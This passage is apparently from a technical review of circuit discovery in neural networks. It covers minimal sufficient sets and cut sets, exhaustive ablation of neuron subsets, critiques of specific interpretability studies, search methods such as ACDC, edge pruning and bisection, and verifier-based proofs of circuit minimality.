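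With a dozen components, a computer can convert one list into the other almost instantly, but the conversion becomes hard for large lists. *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* (2026) derives a lower bound on the conversion time that grows faster than any polynomial, provided a standard assumption about computational difficulty is true.

### Components that work against the answer

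Monotonicity is a reasonable assumption for many machines. *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) lists it among the conditions for a "coherent" system, in which a working part never contributes to a failure. A NOT gate violates the condition because it can turn a part's normal operation into a cause of failure. Language models violate it too. GPT-2 small's negative name movers lower the margin when they work normally, and Kadem and Zheng describe other cases where removing a head improves performance.

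One such component is enough to break the relation between the two kinds of set. Suppose p adds 2 to the margin, s adds 3, and n subtracts 2. The behaviour counts as surviving if the margin is at least 2.

| Intact components | Margin | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| p, s, n | 3 | Survives |
| p, n | 0 | Fails |
| s, n | 1 | Fails |
| p, s | 5 | Survives |
| p | 2 | Survives |
| s | 3 | Survives |
| n | −2 | Fails |
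| None | 0 | Fails |

Either p or s is sufficient alone, so the minimal sufficient sets are {p} and {s}. If the relation held, the only minimal cut set would be {p,s}. But ablating either one alone breaks the behaviour, because n remains and the other component cannot outweigh it. Although neither p nor s is indispensable, a sweep would make both look so.

Even without monotonicity, a set that shares a component with every minimal sufficient set is a cut set, because that part of the proof does not use monotonicity. But a cut set no longer has to share a component with every minimal sufficient set.

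Opposing components also undermine a common test of minimality, in which the researcher removes one member of the circuit at a time and checks that each removal breaks the behaviour. This test is enough under monotonicity, because removing more members can never repair the damage, but it can fail without it. Suppose a circuit has three components, which contribute +3, +2 and −2 to its margin, and it counts as faithful if that margin is within 1 of the model's margin of 3. Removing the components one at a time gives margins of 0, 1 and 5, all too far from 3. But removing the last two together leaves a margin of 3, so the first component was sufficient alone.

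Hadad and colleagues construct a similar case from XOR, using a network that outputs 1 when an odd number of its six components are on. Two of the components always compute the same value, so they cancel. Removing one leaves the other uncancelled and causes wrong outputs, but removing both leaves the output unchanged. They call a circuit "locally minimal" if no single removal preserves the behaviour and "subset-minimal" if no removal of any size does. Their three-component circuit is locally minimal even though one of its components is sufficient alone.

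They also prove that a greedy pass always ends with a subset-minimal circuit when monotonicity holds. Without monotonicity, this isn't guaranteed, even if the researcher repeats the pass until it removes nothing more.

Requiring a circuit to work for every combination of values the excluded components could take guarantees monotonicity, provided these include the values they take on the inputs being tested. Adding a component to the circuit then only removes a source of variation, so it cannot make a faithful circuit fail. But proving that a circuit works for a continuous range of values is slow. Even for small image classifiers, Hadad and colleagues needed between 3 and 90 minutes on average, depending on the dataset, to find one such circuit. For a language model, testing every subset of a small group for violations of monotonicity is more practical.

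### The exhaustive procedure

The full test has seven steps:

1. Choose the candidates. They should include likely backups and components that oppose the answer, as well as those with large single effects.
2. Choose the replacement values, and decide whether components outside the group will stay intact or be ablated in every run.
3. Fix a threshold before seeing the results. For example, the behaviour might count as surviving if the margin stays above half its clean value.
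4. Ablate each subset in turn and record the margin.
5. Go through the sufficient sets from smallest to largest, and keep each one that contains none of the sets already kept. These are the minimal sufficient sets. Do the same with the ablated sets that break the behaviour to get the minimal cut sets.
6. Compare the minimal sets. Two that share no component are disjoint alternatives, and a component that belongs to every minimal sufficient set is indispensable.
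7. Compare each joint effect with the sum of the single effects, and calculate the interaction for every pair.

Each extra candidate doubles the number of runs. Twelve candidates take 4,096 runs per prompt, 16 take 65,536 and 20 take more than a million.

The decision in step 2 determines what "sufficient" means. If the researcher leaves everything outside the group intact, a set is sufficient when it can perform the task together with those outside components. The set has to perform the task alone only if the researcher ablates everything else in the model.

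The results also show whether monotonicity holds, with no further runs. The researcher checks whether adding one component ever makes a sufficient set insufficient. With 12 candidates, this takes 24,576 comparisons, which a computer can make in a moment. If the check finds violations, the researcher has to read each kind of minimal set directly from the results instead of calculating one from the other.

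The threshold can change how many minimal sets there are. *ApproxBrain* (2026) looks for the fewest neurons that preserve the output of a network model constrained by the wiring of a real nervous system. At a tolerance of 0.05, the smallest set is unique and has 148 neurons. At 0.10, different sets of 148 or 149 neurons also pass. Steps 5 and 6 are therefore worth repeating at several thresholds, which again needs no new runs.

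Step 7 can also compute interactions among more than two components, because every joint effect is already recorded. In the five-component example, suppose the margin is 3 when the behaviour survives and 0 when it fails. The interaction between a and b is 3 − 0 − 0 = +3, which is positive, as in any OR arrangement. The interactions of c with a and with b are both 3 − 3 − 0 = 0. The three-way term is the joint effect of all three minus their single effects and pair interactions, or 3 − 3 − 3 = −3. It is negative because losing both a and b does no further damage once c is gone.

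### Twelve neurons and a Lion King riddle

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) is the most thorough published use of this procedure on a language model. It was prompted by an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire about a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. The model Qwen3-32B answered correctly with a probability above 0.9. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead, while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers made almost no difference. Yavuz asked how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary, and whether a different set could have the same effect.

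Yavuz could not fit the 32-billion-parameter model on the available hardware, so the main experiment, Study 2, used the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Yavuz wrote 20 two-hop questions, which a model can answer by first working out an intermediate fact, called the bridge. For example, "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" requires the model to identify Simba before answering "Scar". Other questions ask for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, or the continent of the country whose capital is Nairobi.

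The models got almost all the separate facts right but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. Yavuz kept a question for a model if the model got both hops and the combined question right, with a clean margin of at least 1. The margin is the logit of the answer's first token minus the logit of the bridge's first token. This left 11 questions each for Qwen and Llama and 10 for Gemma.

For each question, Yavuz then chose 12 MLP neurons. Yavuz used a gradient estimate to pick the 300 most promising neurons and measured the effect of each individually, then kept the six with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect. The replacement values came from the first-hop question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", whose answer is "Simba". Yavuz replaced values only at the last token of the prompt. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets for every question, for a total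 of 131,072 combinations across the three models.

An answer "flips" if the joint effect exceeds the clean margin, so that the model prefers the bridge to the correct answer.

| Result | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole group flips the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Generated text starts with the bridge | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| 12 random neurons flip the answer | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
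| Size of smallest flipping subset, by question | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Flipping an answer never required overwriting the whole group. Overwriting one or two neurons could be enough for seven of the ten flipped Llama questions, and no flipped question in any model needed more than eight. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. The effect grew smoothly as Yavuz overwrote more neurons.

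The effects were specific to each question. The subsets with the largest effects on one wording nearly always had the largest effects on other wordings of the same question, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. On different questions, ablating the same neurons typically lowered the margin by only 9% to 18%.

Yavuz made two corrections that show how easily the counts can change. Yavuz first checked minimality by removing one neuron at a time, then replaced this with a check of every proper subset. Yavuz also stopped counting ties as flips and required the effect to exceed the clean margin. Ties were common because the models ran in a low-precision number format, and this second correction reduced the number of Qwen's questions with disjoint alternatives from four to three and changed the sizes of three minimal subsets.

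### Nearly additive effects

Yavuz also compared each subset's effect with a constant multiple of the sum of its neurons' individual effects. This fit explained 90% of the variation in Qwen, 89% in Llama and 84% in Gemma. The constants were 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83, so joint effects tended to be about a fifth smaller than the sum. Few pairs had an interaction large enough to count: 4 of 726 in Qwen, 7 of 726 in Llama and 11 of 660 in Gemma.

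These figures are weak evidence that the pairs do not interact. Because of the low precision, repeated measurements of the same subset differed by as much as 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model. Yavuz counted an interaction only if it was at least three times this noise level and at least 5% of the whole group's effect. For the noisiest model, an interaction of 1.4 logits would not have counted. A constant below 1 suggests that there were many negative interactions too small to detect separately but large enough to matter in total.

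The quality of the fit mostly reflects how well the sum predicts the effects of ablating medium-sized groups, since about 61% of the 4,096 subsets contain five to seven neurons. Only 66 subsets are pairs, so the fit provides little information about them.

### Changing an answer and producing one

Yavuz describes small groups of neurons as sufficient, but the experiments show only that overwriting them is enough to change the answer. They do not show that the neurons can perform the task alone, because the rest of the model worked as usual in every run. Nobody tested whether four neurons could produce "Scar" with everything else ablated. In the terms used above, a minimal flipping subset is a kind of minimal cut set, because disabling it breaks the correct behaviour.

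The group is also an unusual cut set because the replacement values favour a particular wrong answer. Across the questions, overwriting the group typically raised the bridge's logit by 4.1 and lowered the correct answer's by 3.7. Yavuz tested the same neurons with values from a different two-hop question, which do not supply the right bridge. The median loss was then 85% to 92% of the clean margin, compared with 152% to 189% for the original replacement values. Roughly half the effect therefore came from losing or disturbing what the neurons normally carry. The rest depended on the inserted values and was usually needed to flip the answer.

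Disjoint flipping subsets show that an intervention can change the answer at several separate places. Two disjoint sufficient sets would be evidence of redundancy, since either could produce the behaviour without the other, but two disjoint cut sets are closer to evidence of the opposite. In an OR arrangement with two copies, every cut set has to contain both copies, so no two cut sets can be disjoint. In the five-component example, the cut sets {c} and {a,b} are disjoint because the behaviour needs something from each of them.

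Additive effects can also produce disjoint sets of neurons that each flip the answer. Suppose overwriting any of four neurons lowers the margin by 1.1. If the clean margin is 2, any two neurons flip the answer, so the four can be split into two such pairs. If the clean margin is 4, flipping the answer takes all four, which leaves no second set. The neurons have the same effects in both cases, and only the clean margin differs.

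Yavuz's results fit this explanation. Of the 15 flipped questions with a clean margin below 4, 13 had disjoint flipping subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz treats this as exploratory, because the cut-off of 4 came from looking at the Qwen results and the questions with high margins may differ in other ways. In the nine high-margin questions without disjoint alternatives, every pair of flipping subsets shared a neuron, but the same neuron need not be in all of them. For example, the sets {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3} overlap in pairs but have no common member.

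The starting margin is probably only part of the explanation. If the effects added exactly and none were negative, two disjoint subsets could each flip the answer only when the whole group's effect was more than twice the clean margin. The median effect was below that in all three models, so at most five questions per model could have met the condition. Llama and Gemma each had seven questions with disjoint subsets that each flipped the answer, so in at least two questions for each model, those subsets must have done much of the same damage.

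This small, single-author study used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and compared each group with only one random group. Its main limitation for research on redundancy is that Yavuz selected neurons by their measured or estimated individual effects, which are both zero for a perfect backup. Testing every subset cannot reveal a component that was never in the group, so the 12 neurons may have had substitutes elsewhere in the model. A separate problem is that in another of the paper's experiments, on questions about capitals, zeroing neurons had a large effect even though they seemed to carry nothing specific to the question.

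### Any eight of sixteen heads

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) makes a much stronger claim about interchangeable components. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8 when the prompt uses "Q:" and "A:" labels, but answers correctly in a simpler format. Sandoval copied attention values in layer 10 from a correct run into an incorrect one. According to the paper, copying any 8 of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads always repaired the answer, copying 7 or fewer never did, and copying odd-numbered heads never helped.

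If this is true, each of the 12,870 sets of eight even heads is a minimal sufficient set for the repair. Once all 16 even heads have been copied, undoing the repair would require withdrawing nine of them, so there would be 11,440 minimal cut sets. No head would be indispensable. Copying seven or fewer heads would show no effect.

Sandoval says the experiment tested every combination of 1 to 16 heads, with 50 trials each. The sets of eight alone would require 643,500 trials. But Sandoval reports only about 3,000 trials for the whole study, enough for 60 combinations, and a computing time of four to five hours. Finishing the sets of eight in five hours would require about 36 trials per second, but Sandoval ran prompts one at a time.

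The paper does not report how many sets of eight heads Sandoval tested. It mentions 100 trials at the boundary between seven and eight heads. If those were all the trials on sets of eight, and each used a different set, they covered less than 1% of the 12,870 possible sets.

The trials also provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials would. Sandoval used fixed random seeds and always took the model's most probable next token, so repeating the same intervention on the same prompt should give the same result every time. If so, 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials on one prompt are little more informative than a single success.

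Other parts of the paper conflict with the claim. A chart shows each even head repairing the answer alone in every trial, which contradicts the threshold of eight, but a table shows single heads never succeeding. The introduction says that the repair needs all 32 heads. Sandoval also reports success on four of five pairs of numbers, but the model made the error on only two of those pairs, and the intervention repaired only one.

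Checking the threshold exhaustively for a given prompt is feasible, since it would take one run for each of the 65,536 subsets of the even heads. A smaller random sample would also be informative, because if only 1% of the sets of eight failed, 300 sets drawn at random would include at least one failure about 95% of the time.

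## Searching when there are too many subsets to test

Testing every subset is practical for about a dozen components. A researcher who does not know which dozen to choose has to search the whole model, and the number of subsets grows very quickly with the number of components.

### Counting the combinations

The table shows how many groups GPT-2 small's 144 heads can form and how long it would take to ablate every group once at 1,000 runs per second.

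| Heads ablated together | Combinations | Time for 1 prompt | Time for 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,296 | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 3 | 487,344 | 8 minutes | 14 hours |
| 4 | 17.2 million | 4.8 hours | 20 days |
| 5 | 481 million | 5.6 days | 1.5 years |
| Any number | 2.2 × 10^43 | 7 × 10^32 years | 7 × 10^34 years |

Testing every triple is therefore feasible in this model. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which form 178 million triples, and each run takes longer.

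A model has many more edges than heads. Each head in GPT-2 small has three inputs (its query, key and value), and each input receives an edge from every earlier head and MLP and from the token vectors. Including the edges that lead into the MLPs and the output, the model has about 32,500 edges, which form 528 million pairs. At the same speed, testing every pair would take six days for one prompt and 1.7 years for 100. Testing every triple would take 181 years for one prompt.

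### Which questions are hard

A clever algorithm might find the important sets without testing them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied when this is possible for multilayer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a component. Three of their questions concern a given network, a known input or set of inputs, and a size limit u:

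- Can u or fewer neurons reproduce the network's output on their own?
- Can ablating u or fewer neurons change the output?
- Can patching u or fewer neurons make the network give a chosen output?

They prove that all three are NP-complete. A proposed answer to such a problem is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one in every case in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Most computer scientists believe none exists. The question about reproducing the output is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because even checking one circuit then means considering all the inputs. Limiting the network to a few layers does not remove the difficulty.

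Accepting an approximate answer does not help much either. Adolfi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or get as close to the minimum size, in percentage terms, as the researcher wants. They also rule out efficient randomised algorithms that are usually right. These results all rest on standard assumptions about computational difficulty. The percentage result does not by itself exclude an efficient algorithm that always finds a circuit at most, say, twice the minimum size.

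Some easier problems are tractable. One is checking whether the output stays the same no matter which k or fewer members of a chosen group are ablated. The time this takes grows steeply with the size of the group but not with the size of the network, so researchers can test every subset of a group of 12 neurons in a large model. Another is finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be necessary for doing so, though the rest of the circuit may be superfluous.

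These worst-case results mean that no efficient method works for every network, but trained networks could be much easier to search than the networks that make the problem hard. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have internal structure that helps, such as redundancy, but they think the evidence so far is against it. Their proofs concern neurons in MLPs, so they apply to neuron-level searches in transformers but do not directly cover attention heads. NP-completeness is also useful in practice, because it means researchers can translate the problem into Boolean satisfiability, a standard logic problem for which good solvers exist.

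### Screening by single effects

The simplest search ablates each head alone, keeps the 12 with the largest effects, and tests every subset of those. For GPT-2 small, this takes 144 + 4,096 = 4,240 runs per prompt.

Screening components one at a time misses those that matter only jointly. For example, a shortlist of the heads whose ablation does the most damage would omit name mover 9.6, because ablating it alone raises the margin on the IOI task. Ranking heads by the size of the effect in either direction would help with 9.6, but not with a perfect copy of another component, because ablating the copy alone has no effect.

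Restoring each head alone in a corrupted run would take another 144 runs and would reveal perfect copies. But a component that has a substitute and needs a partner can appear to have no effect in both tests. If the researcher already knows some members of the group, a conditional sweep can find others with little compute.

### Backward elimination

Backward elimination starts with the intact model and removes components as long as the behaviour persists. At each step, the researcher measures the effect of ablating each remaining component, then permanently ablates the one whose loss does the least damage. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so continuing until none were left would take 144 + 143 + … + 1 = 10,440 runs per prompt, about as many as testing every pair.

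Measuring again after each removal matters when components are redundant. A researcher who removed heads in the order of their original effects would remove both members of an OR pair early. Measuring again makes the search keep one of them, as a greedy pass does.

Backward elimination can also stop too soon when components have opposing effects. Hadad and colleagues describe a family of small networks in which one unit computes the answer and the rest form any number of pairs, with the two units in each pair canceling each other. Removing any single unit changes the output, so with 50 pairs the search keeps all 101 units, although one would be enough.

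### ACDC and its threshold

ACDC, the method of Conmy and colleagues, avoids most of the repeated measurements by visiting each edge once, working backwards from the output. At each edge, it takes three steps:

1. Replace what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt.
2. Measure the KL divergence between the resulting output and the intact model's output.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ since the last accepted removal, leave the edge ablated. Otherwise, restore it.

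The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total damage. With τ = 0.01, 1,000 removals could each add 0.009 and together raise the divergence by 9, an enormous change. A lower threshold reduces this risk but keeps more edges that contribute little. Researchers therefore usually repeat the whole search with several thresholds and then test the finished circuit.

An ACDC pass over GPT-2 small takes up to about 32,500 runs on the full set of prompts, and these are hard to run in parallel because each decision depends on the earlier ones. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, report that ACDC often takes hours to find a circuit. ACDC is still fast in complexity theory's terms, and Adolfi and colleagues write that an algorithm this fast is unlikely to solve the hard problem of finding a minimal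 circuit. It is better suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why the circuits it finds can contain unnecessary parts.

Hsu and colleagues propose replacing the ablations with a calculation, so that the search takes seconds. They split each activation into the part that comes from a chosen source, usually the source's deviation from the mean, and everything else. They then use equations to carry both parts through the later layers. This gives every component's contribution to the output, and a pruning step turns the contributions into a circuit.

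On three tasks, including IOI, the method recovered the attention heads in hand-built circuits with an average ROC-AUC of 0.97. This score measures agreement with earlier researchers, so finding a head they overlooked counts as an error. It does not show whether the method would find an undocumented backup.

### Repeating the greedy search in different orders

A greedy pass keeps whichever redundant copy it visits last, so visiting the components in a different order can reveal other copies. If there are two perfect copies and the order is random, each run is equally likely to keep either one. The chance that r runs find both is 1 − 2^(1−r), or 94% after five runs. With three copies, ten runs find all three about 95% of the time.

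Each pass over 144 heads takes 144 runs per prompt, so ten passes take 1,440. Combining the circuits gives a list of components that matter in at least one of them. This list is usually larger than necessary, and it does not show which components can replace one another, so the researcher still has to compare the separate circuits.

A pass in random order is also more likely to find small alternatives than large ones. Suppose one head, a, can do a job alone, and ten other heads can do it only if all ten are present. If the pass visits any of the ten before a, it removes that head, because a is still doing the job. The other nine are then useless and a becomes essential. The pass keeps the ten heads only if it visits a before all of them, which happens in one run out of 11 on average. Ten passes would miss the ten-head alternative 39% of the time.

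### Learned masks

Instead of deciding on each edge in turn, a researcher can train a mask that covers all of them. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treat circuit discovery as an optimisation problem of this kind. In a typical version, each edge e has a gate zₑ between 0 and 1 and carries

zₑ × (clean value) + (1 − zₑ) × (corrupted value).

Training adjusts the gates to minimise

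(difference from the intact model's output) + λ × (sum of all the gates),

where λ sets the price of keeping an edge. Afterwards, the researcher rounds each gate to 0 or 1. DiscoGP, a related method, learns masks for individual weights as well as for edges. Each training step adjusts every gate at once, so the method avoids a separate test for each edge.

The OR gate shows one way this can fail. If two heads each output 1 and their corrupted values are 0, setting both gates to 0.5 gives a combined input of 1, which is enough to keep the full margin. The penalty is the same as for opening one gate fully and closing the other, so training does not favour either solution. Rounding both gates up keeps both edges, while rounding both down destroys the behaviour. Practical methods therefore push the gates towards 0 or 1 during training, which usually leaves only one of the two heads in the circuit.

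Training can also remove a whole group of weak edges, as ACDC's threshold can, because each edge contributes too little on its own. Suppose 100 edges each add 0.05 to the margin, the training loss counts lost margin, and the penalty λ is 0.1 per edge. Removing all 100 edges adds 5 to the loss in lost margin but subtracts 10 in penalties, so training removes them all.

### Bisection

When a behaviour depends on one critical head, bisection can find it among 144 heads in at most eight tests. The researcher first ablates 72 of the heads. If the behaviour breaks, the critical head is among them, and if the behaviour survives, the head is among the other 72. Repeating this on the remaining candidates leaves 36, then 18, 9, at most 5, 3, 2, and finally 1.

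Binary search fails when two heads form an OR pair and one falls in each half. Ablating either half changes nothing, because the head in the other half is enough to produce the behaviour. A researcher who tests only the first half will wrongly conclude that the critical head is in the second. The search then continues through smaller groups, where ablation still changes nothing, and ends at an arbitrary head. Ablating this head alone would reveal the mistake.

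Hadad and colleagues set out a version of bisection, introduced by Adolfi and colleagues, that avoids this problem by ablating everything up to a certain position in a list. Number the heads from 1 to 144 and suppose that the redundant pair is heads 30 and 100. The search goes as follows:

| Heads ablated | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1–72 | Survives |
| 1–108 | Breaks |
| 1–90 | Survives |
| 1–99 | Survives |
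| 1–103 | Breaks |
| 1–101 | Breaks |
| 1–100 | Breaks |

Ablating heads 1–99 preserves the behaviour, but ablating head 100 as well breaks it, so head 100 is a breaking point. The remaining circuit, heads 100–144, is quasi-minimal, and head 100 is the only one of its 45 heads that matters.

A researcher can then find the other copy by keeping head 100 ablated, restoring the other heads, and searching heads 1–99 in the same way. This takes seven more tests and identifies head 30. One last test confirms that ablating heads 30 and 100 together breaks the behaviour. The whole search takes 15 tests, compared with up to 10,296 for trying every pair. If restoring components never breaks the behaviour, further rounds can find larger cut sets, using roughly eight tests per member.

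In a real network, most of these tests ablate dozens of heads at once, so many small losses may add up until ablating one more head takes the margin below the threshold. That head is a breaking point only because of its place in the list, and a different order would give a different breaking point. The method therefore works best when a few components produce most of the behaviour.

### Random subsets and a fitted model

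Another approach is to ablate many random subsets and fit an equation to the results:

Δ(S) ≈ (sum of wᵢ for each i in S) + (sum of wᵢⱼ for each pair in S).

Here wᵢ estimates the effect of head i alone and wᵢⱼ estimates the interaction between heads i and j. For 144 heads, the equation has 10,440 unknowns. Ordinary regression needs at least that many runs, so it takes no fewer runs than measuring each pair. Assuming that most of the terms are zero reduces the number needed. If only about 50 terms matter, sparse regression may need hundreds or a few thousand runs.

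The size of the subsets involves a trade-off. If each run ablates each head independently with a probability of 5%, it ablates about seven heads on average. A given pair is ablated together in one run out of 400, and a given triple in one out of 8,000. Raising the probability to 20% raises these rates to one in 25 and one in 125, but each run then ablates about 29 heads on average, which may damage the model so badly that individual interactions are hard to detect.

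An equation with only single and pair terms also misrepresents three perfect copies, because ablating them has an effect only when all three are removed. Fitting the equation to random subsets may spread that effect over the three pairs, even though direct measurements show no interaction in any pair. The researcher therefore needs to test the predicted groups with new ablations.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) extends the fitting approach by inferring the circuit from recorded activations, without intervening on each connection. The paper reports that the computation required grows roughly with the square of the number of locations in the model. Activations that vary together may be responding to the same input, so ablation is still needed to test whether the behaviour depends on a connection found this way.

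### Grouping heads by co-activation

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested whether attention heads that become active together form circuits. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on 2,000 examples and record the largest attention weight that each head gives to any token. A high value means that the head is focused on something.
2. Mark each head as "on" in the half of the examples where this value is highest and "off" in the other half.
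3. Fit a model that predicts each head's state from the states of all the others, and use the strength of these links to divide the heads into clusters.
4. Choose a cluster whose heads have strong links to one another, weak links to the rest, and similar known roles.
5. Set the outputs of its heads to zero and compare the damage with that from five random groups of the same size.

Xu calls the last step a closure test. Xu does not define a task in advance, but the method isn't fully unsupervised, because Xu used labels from earlier work to choose both the number of clusters and the cluster to test.

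Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers with about a billion parameters. OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router in each layer sends each token to a few of that layer's 64 MLPs. The synthetic examples contain repeated patterns for the model to continue. In the table, a rise in loss means worse predictions, and the target logit is the logit of the correct next token.

| Model and text | Heads ablated | Change in loss | Average change for random groups | Change in target logit |
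|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −1.57 |
| Pythia, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | −0.64 |
| OLMo, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −4.88 |
| Pythia, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, natural, routing group used to find the heads | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.52 |
| OLMoE, natural, all other examples | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 | +0.24 |

All four groups from the ordinary models passed Xu's test, most clearly OLMo's group on natural text. Ablating it lowered accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%, while ablating any of the random groups slightly reduced the loss. In the synthetic test, ablating five of OLMo's heads did as much damage as ablating all 16 heads in their layer. But the intact model was right on only 1% of those examples, so this result reveals little about how it succeeds at the task. Pythia's group in the synthetic test contained 25 heads across seven layers,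 and Xu considers it too diffuse to call a circuit.

Pythia's result on natural text is harder to interpret. The target logit fell by 3.00, yet the loss hardly changed. Xu attributes this to redundancy, with later layers partly reconstructing what the ablated heads supplied. A simpler explanation is that the logits of competing tokens fell by about as much as the target's, since a shared fall does not affect the model's probabilities. This follows from the definition of the loss, which is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, minus the target logit. The loss rose by only 0.05, so the first term must have fallen by 2.95. Accuracy did drop from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the heads matter, but the large fall in the target logit overstates how much. Measuring the margin between the target logit and competing logits would have avoided this problem.

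In OLMoE, clustering the heads on natural text recovered almost none of their known roles. The clusters' agreement with the labels was 0.006, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.350 for Pythia. Xu suspected that different routes through the model produced different patterns of activity, and so divided the examples into four groups by routing and clustered the heads separately in each. In one group of 637 examples, agreement rose to 0.191. Ten random divisions of the same examples reached at most 0.151, which suggests that the heads' activity does differ by route.

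Even so, the heads this method selected failed the closure test. Ablating them lowered the loss, both on the routing group Xu had used to find them and on the other examples. Since removing these heads improved the model's predictions, they are not a circuit it relies on for those predictions. Xu tested only one mixture-of-experts model with one way of grouping its examples, and used zero ablation throughout, so other models or replacement values might give different results.

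Xu found similar problems with choosing heads by their attention patterns. After Pythia had trained on about a billion tokens, its previous-token heads already attended strongly to the previous token, but ablating them did not harm predictions. In OLMo, the heads that would later attend to the first token barely did so after two billion tokens, but ablating them reduced accuracy much more than ablating random heads did. Attention patterns and co-activation can both suggest groups to test, but measuring a group's effect still requires ablating its members together.

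### Proving that a circuit is minimal

The searches above find circuits that work on the tested prompts, usually with one choice of replacement values. Hadad and colleagues instead use a neural network verifier, a program that can prove statements about a network's output over a continuous range of values. They join the full network and a candidate circuit into one larger network, then use the verifier to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance.

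They did this for four image networks. The table shows the average size of the circuits they proved faithful for every replacement value in a chosen range. The last column shows how often circuits found with ordinary mean ablation passed the same check.

| Images | Components in the network | Average size of proven circuit | Mean-ablation circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport runways | 8 filters | 5.4 | 63% |
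| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 17.0 | 56% |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 34.3 | 41% |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 65.6 | 33% |

The mean-ablation circuits were about the same size as the proven ones, so they did not fail simply because they had fewer components. The proven circuits included more than half of the network in all four cases, because few components can be removed when a circuit must work for every possible replacement value.

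A circuit proven faithful may not be the smallest possible, even if it is subset-minimal, meaning that it contains no smaller faithful circuit. In one of Hadad and colleagues' toy networks, a pair of components is subset-minimal because neither reproduces the output alone, but another component can do so by itself.

Hadad and colleagues' lower bound from cut sets can prove that no smaller circuit exists anywhere in the network, but they calculated it only for the 31-neuron network, using 50 images and cut sets of up to three neurons, or up to 4,991 sets per image. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small would have 497,784 such sets, and checking each one would require a proof about a much larger network rather than just running the model. They acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

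Ordinary ablations can give a weaker bound for a language model. If a researcher finds four cut sets that share no components, every sufficient set must include at least one component from each, so it must have at least four components. The bound holds only for the tested prompts and replacement values, and only under monotonicity, which GPT-2 small's negative name movers can violate.

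## Why a minimal set is rarely the only one

Even when a circuit is proven to be the smallest possible, other circuits of the same size may be equally faithful. For example, if two components are copies of each other, swapping one for the other changes neither the circuit's size nor its faithfulness. Which circuit a search returns can then depend on the order in which it visits candidates or on its random seed. Researchers have looked for such ties in networks small enough to check completely, and more recently in language models.

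### A proof with two copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods are prone to false discoveries like the one in the neuroscience study its title refers to, where a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper says this is largely because many of the questions these methods are used to answer are not identifiable, meaning that the evidence cannot single out one answer.

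The example is a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The four candidate circuits are the empty set, {A}, {B} and {A,B}. Each runs with the nodes outside it set to 0. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong when X is 1. The other three always give the right output.

Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A,B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any score that depends only on the network is the same for both. Only a preference that favours one of the two nodes from the start can break the tie.

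More tests can distinguish between the candidates. Suppose the researcher sets each node by hand to 0 or 1 and compares the network's output with each candidate's. Setting a node that a candidate leaves out doesn't change that candidate's output, because the node is already ablated. In the table, "X" means the output equals the input.

| Test | Whole network | {A} | {B} | {A,B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
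| No intervention | X | X | X | X |
| A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| A set to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| B set to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| B set to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

Only {A,B} matches the network in every row. The two rows that set a node to 0 are ordinary ablations, and they would be enough to rule out both smaller circuits. They amount to the completeness test of Wang and colleagues, which removes the same components from the circuit and the model and then compares the two. Minimality is still useful after these tests. If the network had a third node with no effect on the output, {A,B} would pass every test with or without that node, and only a preference for small circuits would exclude it.

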